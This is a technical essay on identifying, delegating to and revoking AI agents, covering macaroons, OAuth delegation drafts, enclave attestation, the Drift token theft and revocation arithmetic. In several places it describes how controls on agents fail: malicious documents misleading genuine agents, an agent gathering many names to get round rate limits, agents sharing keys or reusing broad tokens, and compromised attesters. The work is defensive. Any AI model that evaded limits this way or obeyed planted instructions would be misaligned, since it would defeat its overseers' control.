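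Run 0977 can't remove the time limit, because it would need s4 and has only s5. Adding "operation = read or write" wouldn't help either, since the earlier read-only caveat still applies. The run could add a tighter limit and pass the result to another run without contacting the file service or an authorisation server.

The macaroon contains neither run's name. The service can verify that the permission derives from the one it gave to 0412, but not whether 0412, 0977 or a thief is using it. If 0412 gave this set of caveats to only one sub-agent, 0412's records would show which one.

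Macaroons can also require an identity check without revealing the user's name to the file service. Run 0412 could add a caveat that a login service must confirm that the user is Priya. It would choose a fresh key and encrypt one copy with the condition for the login service and another copy without it for the file service. If the condition holds, the login service uses the key to create a second macaroon as proof. The file service can verify this proof with its own copy of the key, without learning that the condition was about Priya.

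The drawback is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Verification requires K, and anybody with K could also create new permissions.

### Drafts for agent tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adapts this idea to OAuth and replaces the shared key with signatures. It is an individual draft (version 01, dated 15 June 2026, expiring 17 December 2026).

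An authorisation server signs the first token, which contains the agent's public key and lists the tools it may use and the values it may give them. The agent can then sign a narrower token for a sub-agent's key. If C(T) is the set of tool calls that token T permits, every new token must satisfy

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

and the child may not expire after its parent. In the draft's example, the first token lets an agent read two quarterly reports and search an index, and lasts an hour. The agent derives a token for reading one report, which lasts half an hour and doesn't include the search.

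The sub-agent presents the whole chain and signs a proof that covers the tool and its arguments. Any service that has the authorisation server's public key can check every link without contacting anybody. The child token also contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a similar token from another task.

The draft omits the `sub` claim because, Niyikiza reasons, an agent further down the chain could write any name there, whereas a signature proves that the signer holds the key. The chain therefore records keys but no names, although services can still link requests by key. Niyikiza warns that a chain may also reveal how the agents divided their work, which tools they used and for what task.

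The scheme limits which calls a compromised agent can make, but not how often it makes them. Niyikiza also leaves out a way to revoke individual tokens. The rule for comparing permissions is new, and work to verify it formally is still in progress.

Several other individual drafts propose similar chains:

- Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, also lets a service check offline that no agent has more authority than the one before it (version 01, September 2026, expires 7 March 2027).
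- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, let one registered client sign a narrower token for another (version 03, 24 July 2026, expires 25 January 2027).
- Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, puts the chain in a web request header (version 00, August 2026, expires 4 March 2027).

Unless these drafts merge, services may have to support several incompatible formats. An earlier version of Asor's draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026), states an intention to converge with Niyikiza's.

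The case for narrow permissions is separate from the case for anonymous ones, because a permission can be narrowed without leaving out the agent's name. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026; individual draft, version 03, June 2026, expires 12 December 2026) prevents a child agent from having more authority than its parent, but also gives every agent a persistent identifier.

### Whom to blame

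If anybody who receives a capability can use it, the service's operator may not know whom to blame when something goes wrong. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), accept this as the one criticism of capabilities that nobody had refuted. They distinguish controls that prevent damage from controls that respond to it. A wiki can let strangers edit pages but not the page history, so that somebody can repair any damage. To suspend a vandal, its administrators must also be able to tell editors apart.

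Their answer is a protocol called Horton. Suppose run 0412 wants Scout, an agent from another vendor, to read an invoice. If 0412 simply gave Scout its own capability, the file service would blame 0412 for whatever Scout did. Under Horton:

1. Run 0412 asks the file service to create access for Scout, and supplies an identifier for Scout that works like a public key.
2. The service creates a separate capability, labels it with Scout's identifier and seals it so that only Scout can open it.
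3. Run 0412 passes the sealed package to Scout.
4. Scout opens it and uses the new capability. The service records these requests under Scout's identifier.

If Scout misbehaves, the service can disable Scout's capability and leave 0412's working. The seal prevents 0412 from using Scout's capability and getting Scout blamed for it. Since 0412 could seal a fake package and pretend it came from the service, Scout obtains the capability through a return message that only the service can open.

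Horton puts its checks in small programs between the existing ones, so developers don't have to rewrite their applications. But the file service has to take part each time an agent shares access, so this design loses one of the main advantages of macaroons.

### How much identity comes back

Horton brings back much of identity. The service can distinguish Scout from 0412, link Scout's requests and block Scout alone. But the identifier only needs to mean something to the parties involved, and 0412 introduces Scout without an attester vouching for it. The service grants access because 0412 shared it, and uses the identifier only to assign blame or withdraw access.

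The introduction is weak evidence about who Scout is, because run 0412 could invent Scout, misbehave under that identifier and then introduce another. Miller and colleagues would therefore have the service blame Scout instead of 0412 only once it knows that the two are independent. It would need outside evidence for that, possibly from an attester.

Bucci and colleagues think a chain of responsibility can work without names that everybody recognises. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the permission, each person who delegated it holds the next person responsible. With such a chain, the company in McGuinness's planner-agent story would still have had to wait for the vendor to find the instance. But if the vendor had derived a separate permission for each instance, the company could have blocked the permission shown in its log without knowing which instance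 held it.

The chain breaks if agents share their keys or forward requests for one another. Bucci and colleagues consider this likely when a rule against passing on permissions gets in the way of a task, so they advise against such rules. Niyikiza does let the authorisation server limit the length of a chain, but warns that too low a limit may push agents to reuse broader tokens.

Bucci and colleagues also doubt that the last name in the chain is very useful when it belongs to an AI agent. They compare it to the serial number of a car that has just hit yours, which matters less than who was driving. An agent that lasts a few seconds cannot usefully be held responsible, and they think this removes most of the benefit of tracing responsibility to it. They would instead trace it to the person who gave the agent its task, or to the provider of the agent or model. But they think it may be unfair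 to blame someone for a harmless instruction that the agent carried out harmfully.

Somebody also has to decide who receives the first permission. Niyikiza leaves this to the authorisation server, which must verify the agent's identity before it issues the first token. Later services in the chain can do without the agent's name partly because the authorisation server has already checked it.

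## What counts as the same agent, and who can vouch for it

If an authorisation server has to verify an agent's identity before issuing the first token, somebody must decide what that identity refers to. A vendor can give run 0412 a new key, replace its model or copy it to another machine, and 0412 can start other runs. Whether the invoice service is then still dealing with the same agent depends on what "0412" refers to. The service can't look inside the vendor's machines, so it has to rely on someone else to vouch for the answer.

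*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to settle what counts as the same agent, proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. The paper compared this to an aircraft's ID, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other 747s. The comparison fits copies less well, because a chat session is much easier to duplicate than an aircraft.

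The question was still open at the end of 2026. Flanagan mentions no decision in her December account of the IETF session on software and instances, held jointly by the OAuth and workload identity (WIMSE) groups. She asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent for part of a task, and thinks the answer depends on why the service wants to identify agents.

### Five candidates and four changes

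An agent's name could refer to its key, its model and configuration, or a single session under an identifier that an attester assigns. It could also refer to a code hash, which changes if the agent's program changes, or to a persona, an agent such as "Priya's bookkeeping assistant" that continues across sessions and versions.

Four ordinary events show how these kinds of name differ. In the first, the vendor moves run 0412 to another machine and gives it a new key. In the second, the vendor replaces 0412's model halfway through a task. In the third, somebody copies the whole process, including its memory and key, and runs both copies. In the fourth, 0412 starts run 0977 to list the overdue invoices. The table shows what counts as the same agent in each case under each kind of name.

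| The name refers to | New key | New model | Copied process | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Different agent, because the key was the name | Same agent, because the key doesn't depend on the model | Same agent, because both copies hold the key | Different agent, if it has its own key |
| Code hash | Same agent, because the program hasn't changed | Same agent, unless the hash also covers the model | Same agent, because the code is identical | Same agent, if it runs the same program |
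| Model and configuration | Same agent, because neither has changed | Different agent | Same agent, because the copy has both | Different agent, if it has another model or other tools |
| Session | Same agent, if the attester signs the new key under the old name | Same agent, because the run continues | Same agent, until the attester notices the copy | Different agent, because the attester assigns a new name |
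| Persona | Same agent, if the owner links the new key to the name | Same agent, if the owner keeps the name | Same agent, because both copies can claim the name | The owner decides |

The "copied process" column is the most troubling because a copy counts as the original under every kind of name, even though the two may later act differently. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a program image, a model file or an API key any number of times, and that nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies.

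All 1,000 runs of Ledger share the same code hash and model, so these describe a class rather than a particular run. They can also change too easily. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that hashes the model's parameters and the software version into an agent's identity document, so that any modification invalidates the identity. Under that rule, a security patch would turn every run of Ledger into a new agent.

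Treating the session as the agent works best for handling new keys and sub-agents, but a session ends with its task, so it can't keep a reputation from one month to the next. A persona lasts long enough to keep one, but after a year Priya's assistant might have a different model, instructions and key, and only the owner's records would connect it to the original.

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper recommends both an identity that persists across many sessions and a separate identity for each running instance. These are compatible if a credential contains two names, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly. It also allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one service account with a group label, in which case a sub-agent would have the same identity as its parent.

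### A new model under an old name

Whether a new model makes a new agent depends on the rule the service applies. If the invoice service is counting 0412's requests, it should continue the same count after the model changes. If it admitted 0412 because somebody had tested the old model, it should reconsider that decision.

McGuinness handles this by keeping the name and adding the model as a separate claim. His Agent Instance Profile is still an individual draft (version 00, July 2026, expiring 5 January 2027). In its worked example, a project tracker lets an agent with an older model read issues but requires model version 7 or later to change them.

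The claim can be out of date. Suppose Ledger's attester states at 14:00 that 0412 uses version 7.3, and the authorisation server issues a token that lasts thirty minutes. At 14:05 the vendor switches 0412 to version 6 to save money. The token still lists 7.3, so the tracker would accept changes from 0412 until 14:30. The draft requires the attester to sign new evidence before 0412 obtains further tokens, but the server can't detect that the model has changed. If 0412 refreshes its token without new evidence, the server copies 7.3 from its records, and the error can last as long as the refresh token does.

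McGuinness therefore recommends requiring fresh evidence at each refresh and keeping token lifetimes short compared with the time between model upgrades. The gap may be longer on platforms that send the claims through OAuth's attestation-based client authentication, because some attesters in that scheme issue evidence that lasts for hours or days.

Even a current claim covers only the main model the vendor has configured. The platform may send individual operations to other models without invalidating the claim, so a claim of "7.3" doesn't establish that version 7.3 decided to change an issue.

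An attacker could also replace the model file while the agent keeps its credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests listing the approved model's hash and version in a signed manifest and checking that the loaded model matches it. Anyone outside the vendor would need a reason to believe the result.

### Measuring what a machine has loaded

Remote attestation is meant to supply that reason. It relies on a processor with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area designed to keep out the operating system and even the machine's owner. For Ledger it would work roughly like this:

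1. The vendor loads Ledger's program into an enclave.
2. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded. This hash is the measurement, m.
3. The processor signs m with a key built into the hardware. The signed statement is a "quote".
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares m with the hash of the version it approves.

If the two hashes match, the verifier knows that a genuine processor loaded exactly this version. This is much stronger evidence than the vendor's word, but it doesn't identify a particular run. If the vendor loads the same program into 1,000 enclaves, all of them produce the same m, so N is 1,000. A measurement by itself is therefore a category attestation, because it proves only that something is running this version of Ledger.

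The signature on the quote might narrow this down by revealing which processor made it, unless the hardware hides that with a scheme such as Direct Anonymous Attestation. Even if the signature reveals the processor, it might identify only the server and not the run, as with a TPM.

To single out a run, the quote has to cover something that only this run has. In the procedure that the Coalition for Secure AI describes, the enclave generates its own key pair and the quote covers both the measurement and the key:

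quote = Sign(m, H(pk))

Here pk is the enclave's public key and H is a hash function. An attestation service checks the quote and issues a short-lived credential for that key. When run 0412 later signs a request, the invoice service can verify that the signer holds the key and that the key came from an enclave running the approved program.

This changes the "copied process" column of the table. A copy on another machine has the same code, but not the private key inside the first enclave. It has to generate its own key and obtain its own quote, so a service can tell the two apart. The quote contains no lasting name, so if 0412 moves to another machine, where its new enclave has a new key, only an attester's records can show that the run is continuing under that key.

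The separation also depends on the program not sharing its key. A vendor might write Ledger so that one enclave passes its key to fifty others, for instance to let any of them answer a request. All fifty would run the approved code and produce valid signatures with the same key. To rule this out, a verifier would have to examine the program as well as its hash. Otsuka and colleagues consider the replication of enclaves across machines an unsolved problem and call for research on how to detect it.

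If Ledger calls a model on another company's servers, the measurement m covers the program that makes the call but not the model. It also doesn't cover the documents 0412 reads later. Otsuka and colleagues note that an enclave will keep running an agent that malicious instructions have taken over, because the code hasn't changed.

### Checks without special hardware

SPIRE, a program that issues SPIFFE identities to running workloads, makes a comparable check in software. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it examines the process requesting a credential, including its user account, the hash of its program image and details of its cloud machine. It issues the credential only if these match the properties registered for that identity. A rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get Ledger's credential just by asking for it.

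Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity shows which specific execution is making a request, but this is true only if the registered properties single out one execution. Fifty copies of Ledger with the same image and account would all match a rule based on those two properties and receive the same name. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example of a SPIFFE identifier ending in "roles/invoice-agent", which names a role even though it has the form of an individual address.

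### Binding Agent ID

BAID, a research system, tries to make the program itself the agent's identity, without trusted hardware. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a key shows who holds it but not what code is running. A thief with an agent's key could run a different program and sign its output as the agent.

An AgentID combines a cryptographic commitment to the program (in effect, its hash), a hash of the agent's security profile, the user's identifier and a readable name. The profile includes a template of the owner's face. A contract on a blockchain records the AgentID so that others can look it up.

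When the agent deals with somebody else, it proves in order that the operator's face resembles the stored template closely enough, that the profile matches the hash on the blockchain, and that the registered program carried out each step of the conversation. The agent produces these proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which shows that a program ran correctly without revealing its private data. Each proof verifies the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a step.

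This would stop the thief with a different program, because altered code no longer matches the commitment, but it would not reveal a second copy of the right program. In Lin and colleagues' example, a laptop retailer's sales adviser has a code hash, a profile hash and a user identifier that belongs to the whole sales division. If the retailer ran fifty copies, all could share this AgentID and produce valid proofs. The face check limits who can start the agent, but the same person could start several copies.

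The system also does little to verify which model the agent uses. The agent can prove that a reply came from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which model on that server produced it. Yet even a one-line correction to the agent's own program changes the commitment. The owner can update the details in the blockchain contract, so the contract may be a better lasting identity than the AgentID inside it.

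In the tests, registering an agent used 507,763 units of gas, the measure of computing work on the Ethereum blockchain, and updating one used 128,837. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the proof for the face check took 15 seconds to generate and the proof for the profile took 31. The proof for each of three conversational turns then took between 38 and 40 seconds. Generating all the proofs for this short exchange took about 162 seconds, but verifying the last one took only 93 milliseconds.

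Lin and colleagues found that the proof grew by about 250 kilobytes at each step and reached 1,236 kilobytes after three turns. At that rate, a 100-turn conversation would need a proof of about 25 megabytes. These measurements contradict their appendix, which says the final proof stays between 150 and 250 kilobytes however long the conversation lasts. They argue that the system resists code substitution and impersonation, but report no experiment in which anyone attempted either.

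### AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases an agent's identity on a persistent identifier instead of its code. The agent's owner registers a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that people can create without a central registry. A public document on a blockchain lists the DID's keys. The owner keeps an administrative key for changing the document, while the agent uses a separate key for everyday signatures. If the agent's key changes, the owner can update the document and keep the same DID.

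Issuers add signed credentials about the agent's origin, model, tools and test results. To check the model, an issuer sends a new prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's developer has built into its output. The issuer does this only when granting the credential, so if the owner replaced the model the next day, the credential would still describe the old one until it expired.

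Xu and colleagues recognise that credentials go out of date, and add two checks for when agents meet. In the first, the agent must complete a small task before a deadline, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing the text's hash. In the second, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results.

Both checks help find an agent that is overloaded or has lost its place, but they do little to establish that it is the same agent. A copy with the same key, tools and conversation history would pass both, and a different model that can do the task might too. Matching hashes show that the agent's software has kept the conversation, but not that the model is using it.

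The tests again measured cost, speed and capacity. Xu and colleagues registered identifiers 100 times on an Ethereum test network. Each registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network. They then ran the full procedure with between one and fifty pairs of agents at once. It took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs, including about 6.5 seconds to check the identifier and credentials, while the number of procedures completed per second rose from 0.07 to 3.25. They argue mathematically that forgery is infeasible, but don't report attempting it or testing the watermark.

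BAID thus ties an agent's name to its program and owner, while AgentDID ties the name to keys that the owner can replace. If the program were rewritten, BAID would detect the change and the agent would lose its name, but under AgentDID the agent would keep its name and the change would go undetected. Neither system could distinguish an agent from a perfect copy of it.

### Three kinds of attester

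In all these schemes, somebody has to connect the technical evidence to a name. McGuinness distinguishes three levels of assurance, which he calls tiers:

- Platform self-attestation: the vendor's control plane vouches for the vendor's own runs. It probably knows most about them, but the claims are the vendor's internal records with a signature.
- Hardware-rooted attestation: the attester also uses evidence from an enclave or similar hardware, so claims about the running software don't rest on the vendor's word alone.
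- Independent attestation: somebody other than the platform's operator vouches for the run, such as a company that runs its own agents on another firm's platform.

The third tier may not be the strongest for every claim. If Priya's firm attested to the runs it started on Ledger's platform, it would know which employee had started each one, but it might have to rely on the vendor to identify the model. Hardware can measure a program but has no information about Priya.

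The invoice service may not know which tier it is relying on. McGuinness defines no standard claim for the tier because he regards it as the authorisation server's judgement and doesn't want it to look like an attested fact. The server also may not forward the raw hardware evidence. It can send a rough assurance level in a claim of its own design, which the invoice service would have to know how to interpret. The draft forbids deployments from presenting self-attestation as either of the other tiers, but a dishonest deployment could still do so.

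Who chooses the attester also matters. When a run sends McGuinness's separate statement of evidence, the server accepts only attesters listed in Ledger's registration. When the platform uses attestation-based client authentication instead, the server's operator decides which attesters to trust. If the operator trusted the wrong one, an attester that Ledger's vendor had never approved could create runs under Ledger's client_id. McGuinness advises vendors to agree on a list of acceptable attesters when they register. With attestation-based client authentication, one stolen signing key would also compromise the authentication of the client, the names of its runs and the claims about their models.

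### One name for fifty runs

McGuinness says an authorisation server can't detect reused or pooled identifiers from the evidence. The two are hard to spot for different reasons. Reuse looks like a normal key change. If the attester gives 0412's name to another run, the server receives a valid signature, a familiar name and a new key, exactly as it would if 0412 had moved to another machine.

A pool of runs might be easier to detect. If fifty runs used one name with fifty different keys, a server that tracked keys could notice that many were active at the same time, whereas a single run would normally replace one key with another. But if the fifty runs also shared a key, they would look like a single run making many requests.

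Hardware evidence wouldn't necessarily expose the pool. Each run could load the approved program in a genuine enclave, and the attester could still name them all "0412". The invoice service would receive a token with a unique-looking address, a valid signature and a key from a real enclave, but these would show only that the agent belonged to a category with fifty members.

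## Stolen credentials, duplicate agents and revocation

When an attester gives fifty runs the same name, a service that blocks one of them blocks all fifty. Supporters of individual names therefore argue that naming each run limits damage. If an intruder takes over run 0412, the harm depends on what the run's credential permits and how long the credential keeps working. The response can also do harm, because the vendor may have to stop hundreds of healthy runs to be sure of stopping 0412. Individual names reduce the harm from the response much more than the harm from the intruder.

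### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, intruders copied data from many companies at once using OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites made by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Drift held the tokens because the companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesloft said that the intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

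According to Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruders then exported large amounts of data from "numerous" Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August, and searched it for passwords and keys. The account does not say how many customers were affected. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts.

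The companies involved shut down more and more as they learned what the intruders had:

- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Salesloft's notice asked customers to reconnect but did not mention that anybody had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out.
- On 27 August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced that it had disabled the connection to Drift. A day later it disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products.
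- By 28 August, Google had found that the intruders had also used tokens for Drift's email product to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift.
- On 7 September, the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft came back, SecurityWeek reports, but without Drift, according to Martin, in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*.

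The tokens apparently identified Drift's connection to a particular company, not a chat session or a running copy of the chatbot. Google advised companies to check their logs for the "Drift connection user". The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, disabled the Drift user account in its Salesforce system and revoked its client ID and secrets.

Salesloft could therefore probably have cut off one customer at a time. It revoked everything, presumably because the intruders had reached where Drift kept all the tokens. More specific names would not have changed this, because the intruders could have taken every token even if each had named a different session.

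Binding the tokens to keys would have helped more, if Drift had kept the keys somewhere the intruders couldn't reach. NIST recommends these sender-constrained tokens because they can defeat many thefts of this kind. Shorter token lifetimes would have given limited protection. On 17 August the intruders copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a token that expired after ten minutes would have given them enough time. They were active in Cloudflare's system on five different days and would have needed a new token each time, but they had also stolen refresh tokens, which are used to get new ones.

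The victims could also recognise the intruders without session names. Google published the network addresses and program names the intruders had used. The intruders had deleted the export job, but Cloudflare still reconstructed the theft from its remaining logs. It did so only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August. If every genuine request had named a current chat session, Salesforce might have noticed sooner that some requests named none, but the incident doesn't show whether it would have.

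The case is better evidence of the disruption caused by shutting down a whole class. Salesloft's other products lost their connection to Salesforce for about ten days, and some customers then had to reconcile their data before synchronising again, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from its Salesforce system. It also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse.

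The intruders used the chatbot's credentials directly and no AI agent misbehaved, so the case is not relevant to agents misled by malicious instructions.

### Revoking one run or a thousand

Suppose Ledger has 1,000 runs with ten-minute tokens, renewed at evenly spread times. The invoice service checks each token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. At 14:32 the vendor learns that an intruder controls run 0412.

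| | All runs share one credential | Each run has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that can no longer get tokens | 1,000 | 1 |
| Healthy runs that stop | 999 | 0 |
| Longest that 0412's current token still works | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The same, if the service checks tokens live | Seconds | Seconds |

A token that 0412 obtained at 14:31 works until 14:41 under either arrangement. Its token has five minutes left on average, so an intruder who reads one invoice a second can read another 300 on average and 600 at most.

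The difference is in the other 999 runs. If the vendor needs two hours to replace the shared credential, each healthy run works for about five more minutes and then stands idle for 115, for a total of about 1,915 hours of lost work (999 × 115 minutes).

Individual revocation might also stop the intruder sooner, because the vendor can stop a single run on suspicion alone. Before shutting down every customer's agents, it might spend half an hour confirming the suspicion, which would give the intruder another 1,800 invoices.

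For revocation to take effect before a token expires, the invoice service has to ask the authorisation server whether the token is still valid, which OAuth calls introspection. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends such checks, or revocation lists, even for short-lived tokens. It also recommends that organisations be able to stop one agent without affecting its user's account or other agents. For most tasks, it recommends tokens that last minutes, but the Foundation's members have found agents in production with tokens that last four months. Without live checks, a thief could keep using a four-month token long after the vendor had revoked it.

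Live checks add traffic. If each of the 1,000 runs makes two requests a second, the invoice service has to make 2,000 checks a second. Caching each answer for thirty seconds reduces this to about 33 a second, but an intruder may keep access for up to thirty seconds after the token is revoked. If the authorisation server is unavailable, the service must either refuse every request or accept tokens it cannot check.

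McGuinness, in his draft on client instances (version 01, June 2026, expiring 25 December 2026), says that the shortest of three times limits the delay: the token's lifetime, how long the service remembers an answer, and how long news of the revocation takes to arrive. This is too optimistic if the news goes to the authorisation server first. The delay is then

min(r, p + c)

where r is the time left on the token, p is the time the news takes to reach the server and c is how long the service remembers its last answer. If the vendor takes two minutes to notify the server and the service remembers answers for thirty seconds, 0412 may have two and a half minutes.

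In McGuinness's draft, the server identifies the run to revoke by its attester and name together, since two attesters might use the same name. The server cancels all the run's current tokens, refuses it new ones and cancels its refresh token. Without that last step, 0412 could keep renewing its access. The draft doesn't define a standard message for requesting revocation, so each vendor and server would have to agree on one.

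As written, the rule also misses sub-agents. It matches only the run that is currently acting, so cancelling run 0412 leaves the token of its child, run 0977, in place. The server could find 0977 by checking for 0412's name in 0977's delegation chain, but the draft does not specify this check.

If the authorisation server keeps a private record of which run received which token, the vendor can have the server cut off 0412 without the invoice service seeing a name. The name matters more if the invoice service has to block 0412 on its own. A block on the name still works after 0412 changes its key or replaces its token, which it does within ten minutes. A block on only the token or the key stops working once 0412 replaces it.

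A revocation can also cover more than one run but fewer than all thousand. McGuinness recommends a separate client_id for each customer when a platform needs to keep its customers apart. If Ledger had twenty customers with fifty runs each, the vendor could then stop one customer's fifty runs without identifying the individual runs. This would be the better option if a malicious document had misled all fifty, or if nobody knew which run was responsible.

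McGuinness and the OpenID Foundation argue for individual revocation by explaining how it works, without comparing measured damage under shared and individual credentials. The reports on Drift don't provide that comparison either, because they cover only one of the two arrangements.

### Four designs, four attacks

Revocation matters only after somebody has noticed a problem. The four designs also differ in what an attacker can do before then.

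| What goes wrong | Name every run | Check only the category | Hide the member | Prove only the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes one run's token and key | The thief acts as that run, and the service can block its name | The thief has the whole class's access | The same, and the thief's requests blend in with other members' | The thief gets only what that permission covers |
| An agent gets into a class it doesn't belong to | The name doesn't expose the false claim, but makes the agent easier to remove | The agent gets everything the class may do | The same, and the agent is hard to find | There is no class to fake, unless the first permission depended on one |
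| An intruder controls the attester | The intruder can invent runs and use existing names | The intruder can put any program in the class | The intruder can admit members whom services can't pick out | Later services don't need the attester, but whoever issues the first permission is just as critical |
| A malicious document misleads a genuine agent | Every check passes | Every check passes | Every check passes | Every check passes, but the agent can misuse only what it holds |

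The damage a thief can do with a stolen token depends more on keys and permissions than on whether the token names the agent. If 0412's token is sender-constrained, a thief who copies it without its key cannot use it in any of the designs. If he also has the key, what he can do depends on the token's permissions, so he can do less damage with a token for one invoice than with a token for all of them. The category design is weakest when all the runs share a key. Some anonymous credential schemes can block a leaked secret or limit how often it can be used, which partly makes up for the missing name.

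Naming an agent in its token does little to protect against a false category claim. If an authorisation server wrongly certifies an agent as tested, an invoice service that lets tested agents change invoices will still admit it, even though the service records the agent's correct name. Hidden membership makes the mistake harder to correct, because after an incident the service can't tell which member to question unless somebody holds an opening key.

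A compromised attester does the most harm where services rely on it most. In the naming design, an intruder could make requests as 0412 and get an innocent run blocked. In McGuinness's draft, an intruder who controls the attester usually also needs Ledger's key to log in to the authorisation server. An option in the draft removes this requirement by letting the attester's evidence serve as the login. The requirement also adds little protection if the vendor keeps Ledger's key on the same system as the attester's key.

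Even then, the intruder could not read Priya's invoices without her approval, but could create a run that acts on its own behalf and use whatever access Ledger has in its own right.

No design detects when malicious instructions have misled an agent, because the agent's name, class and permissions are all still genuine, as they were in McGuinness's planner-agent story. The OpenID Foundation concedes that OpenID Federation, its standard for deciding which issuers to trust, does not address malicious instructions.

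Narrow permissions limit what a malicious document can make an agent do. If 0412 can read invoices but can email only Priya's firm, the document can't make it email the invoices to an outsider. But NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more access by exploiting a weakness or finding a forgotten credential.

Another defence is to check the action itself. In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring its own AI agents to get confirmation before certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk from malicious instructions. The rule applies whichever agent is asking, but it helps only if people read what they confirm.

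### What individual names cost

With ten-minute tokens and fresh evidence at each renewal, Ledger's 1,000 runs need 144,000 tokens a day, each with its own piece of evidence. If all the runs shared one token, the server would issue 144 a day. Separate tokens still mean fewer than two tokens and two pieces of evidence per second, which is not much for a modern server.

The server also has to remember the serial number of each piece of evidence until it expires, so that nobody can use it twice. If evidence lasts five minutes, the server holds about 500 serial numbers at a time. A server that runs in several places has to share this list across all of them, and vendors that use the same attester share that attester's part of the list. McGuinness warns that one busy vendor could crowd out the others, and that an intruder with the attester's signing key could flood the list with valid evidence.

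He would let servers skip this check when the run has proved that it holds the key. Anyone who stole the key could then use the same evidence many times before it expires, limited only by how many requests the server allows.

The attester is a more serious cost, because it takes much longer to stop trusting a compromised attester than to stop one run. The vendor removes the attester from Ledger's registration, but the authorisation server may go on using an old copy of the registration and of the attester's keys. Evidence that the attester has already signed also stays valid for a while, as do tokens based on it. McGuinness estimates the worst case by adding these times together. If the server refreshes both copies hourly, evidence lasts five minutes and tokens last ten, the total is

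60 + 60 + 5 + 10 = 135 minutes

In that time an intruder could keep creating new runs of Ledger, each with a valid name, so blocking them one by one would be pointless. Live checks would remove the last ten minutes, since the server must report these tokens as invalid once it has read the new registration.

### One agent with many names

The invoice service might allow each run to read 100 invoices an hour. An agent that obtained fifty names could read 5,000 an hour without exceeding the limit for any one name, and every name would be unique and correctly signed.

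In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that such an attack can distort any process that counts agents. For example, an agent could register identities A, B and C and have them all recommend a fourth identity, D. Anyone who looked up D's reputation would see three recommendations that all came from the same agent.

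They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that people create identities in bulk. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Some people may have good reasons to run that many, but a limit applied to each agent would let the average person use about 88 times that limit.

Blocking is also less effective when a vendor can rename a program at will. If the service blocks run 0412 and the vendor restarts the same program as run 1204, the program gets a clean record and a new allowance. Reid and colleagues make the same point about agents that break an agreement and return under another identity.

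Limits and blocks therefore need proof that two names belong to different agents, which a name alone doesn't provide. The attester would have to promise to give each agent only one name at a time. That promise is hard for outsiders to check, and hard even to define for software that anybody can copy.

Limiting each customer's total use is often easier than counting runs. The invoice service could allow each customer 10,000 invoices an hour, however many runs the customer starts. The customer would then gain nothing from extra names, and the service would need to identify the customer but not the run.

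Reid and colleagues similarly propose tying each agent to a human principal and giving each person at most one root credential. The difficulty is then detecting people who register more than once. Online services usually do this by checking identity documents, phone numbers or payment cards, which the researchers acknowledge is hard at scale. They also suggest looking for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

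### Two agents to approve a payment

Priya's firm might require two agents to approve any payment over €10,000. The simplest check is whether the two approvals contain different names. If the attester gives out names freely, one agent can ask for two, generate a key for each and approve its own payment.

Even two separate processes may not be independent enough. Suppose that an agent wrongly approves a fraudulent invoice with probability p = 0.05. If the two agents err independently, both approve it with probability p² = 0.0025, or one time in 400. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

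p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.8, which is plausible for two copies of the same model reading the same invoice, this is 0.0405, or about one time in 25. The approval from the extra agent then adds very little, although the names, keys and processes really are different. (The error rate and the correlation are invented.)

Agents that discuss the payment first may also lose their independence. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive hostile agent in a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. It would be safer for each agent to decide without seeing the other's answer.

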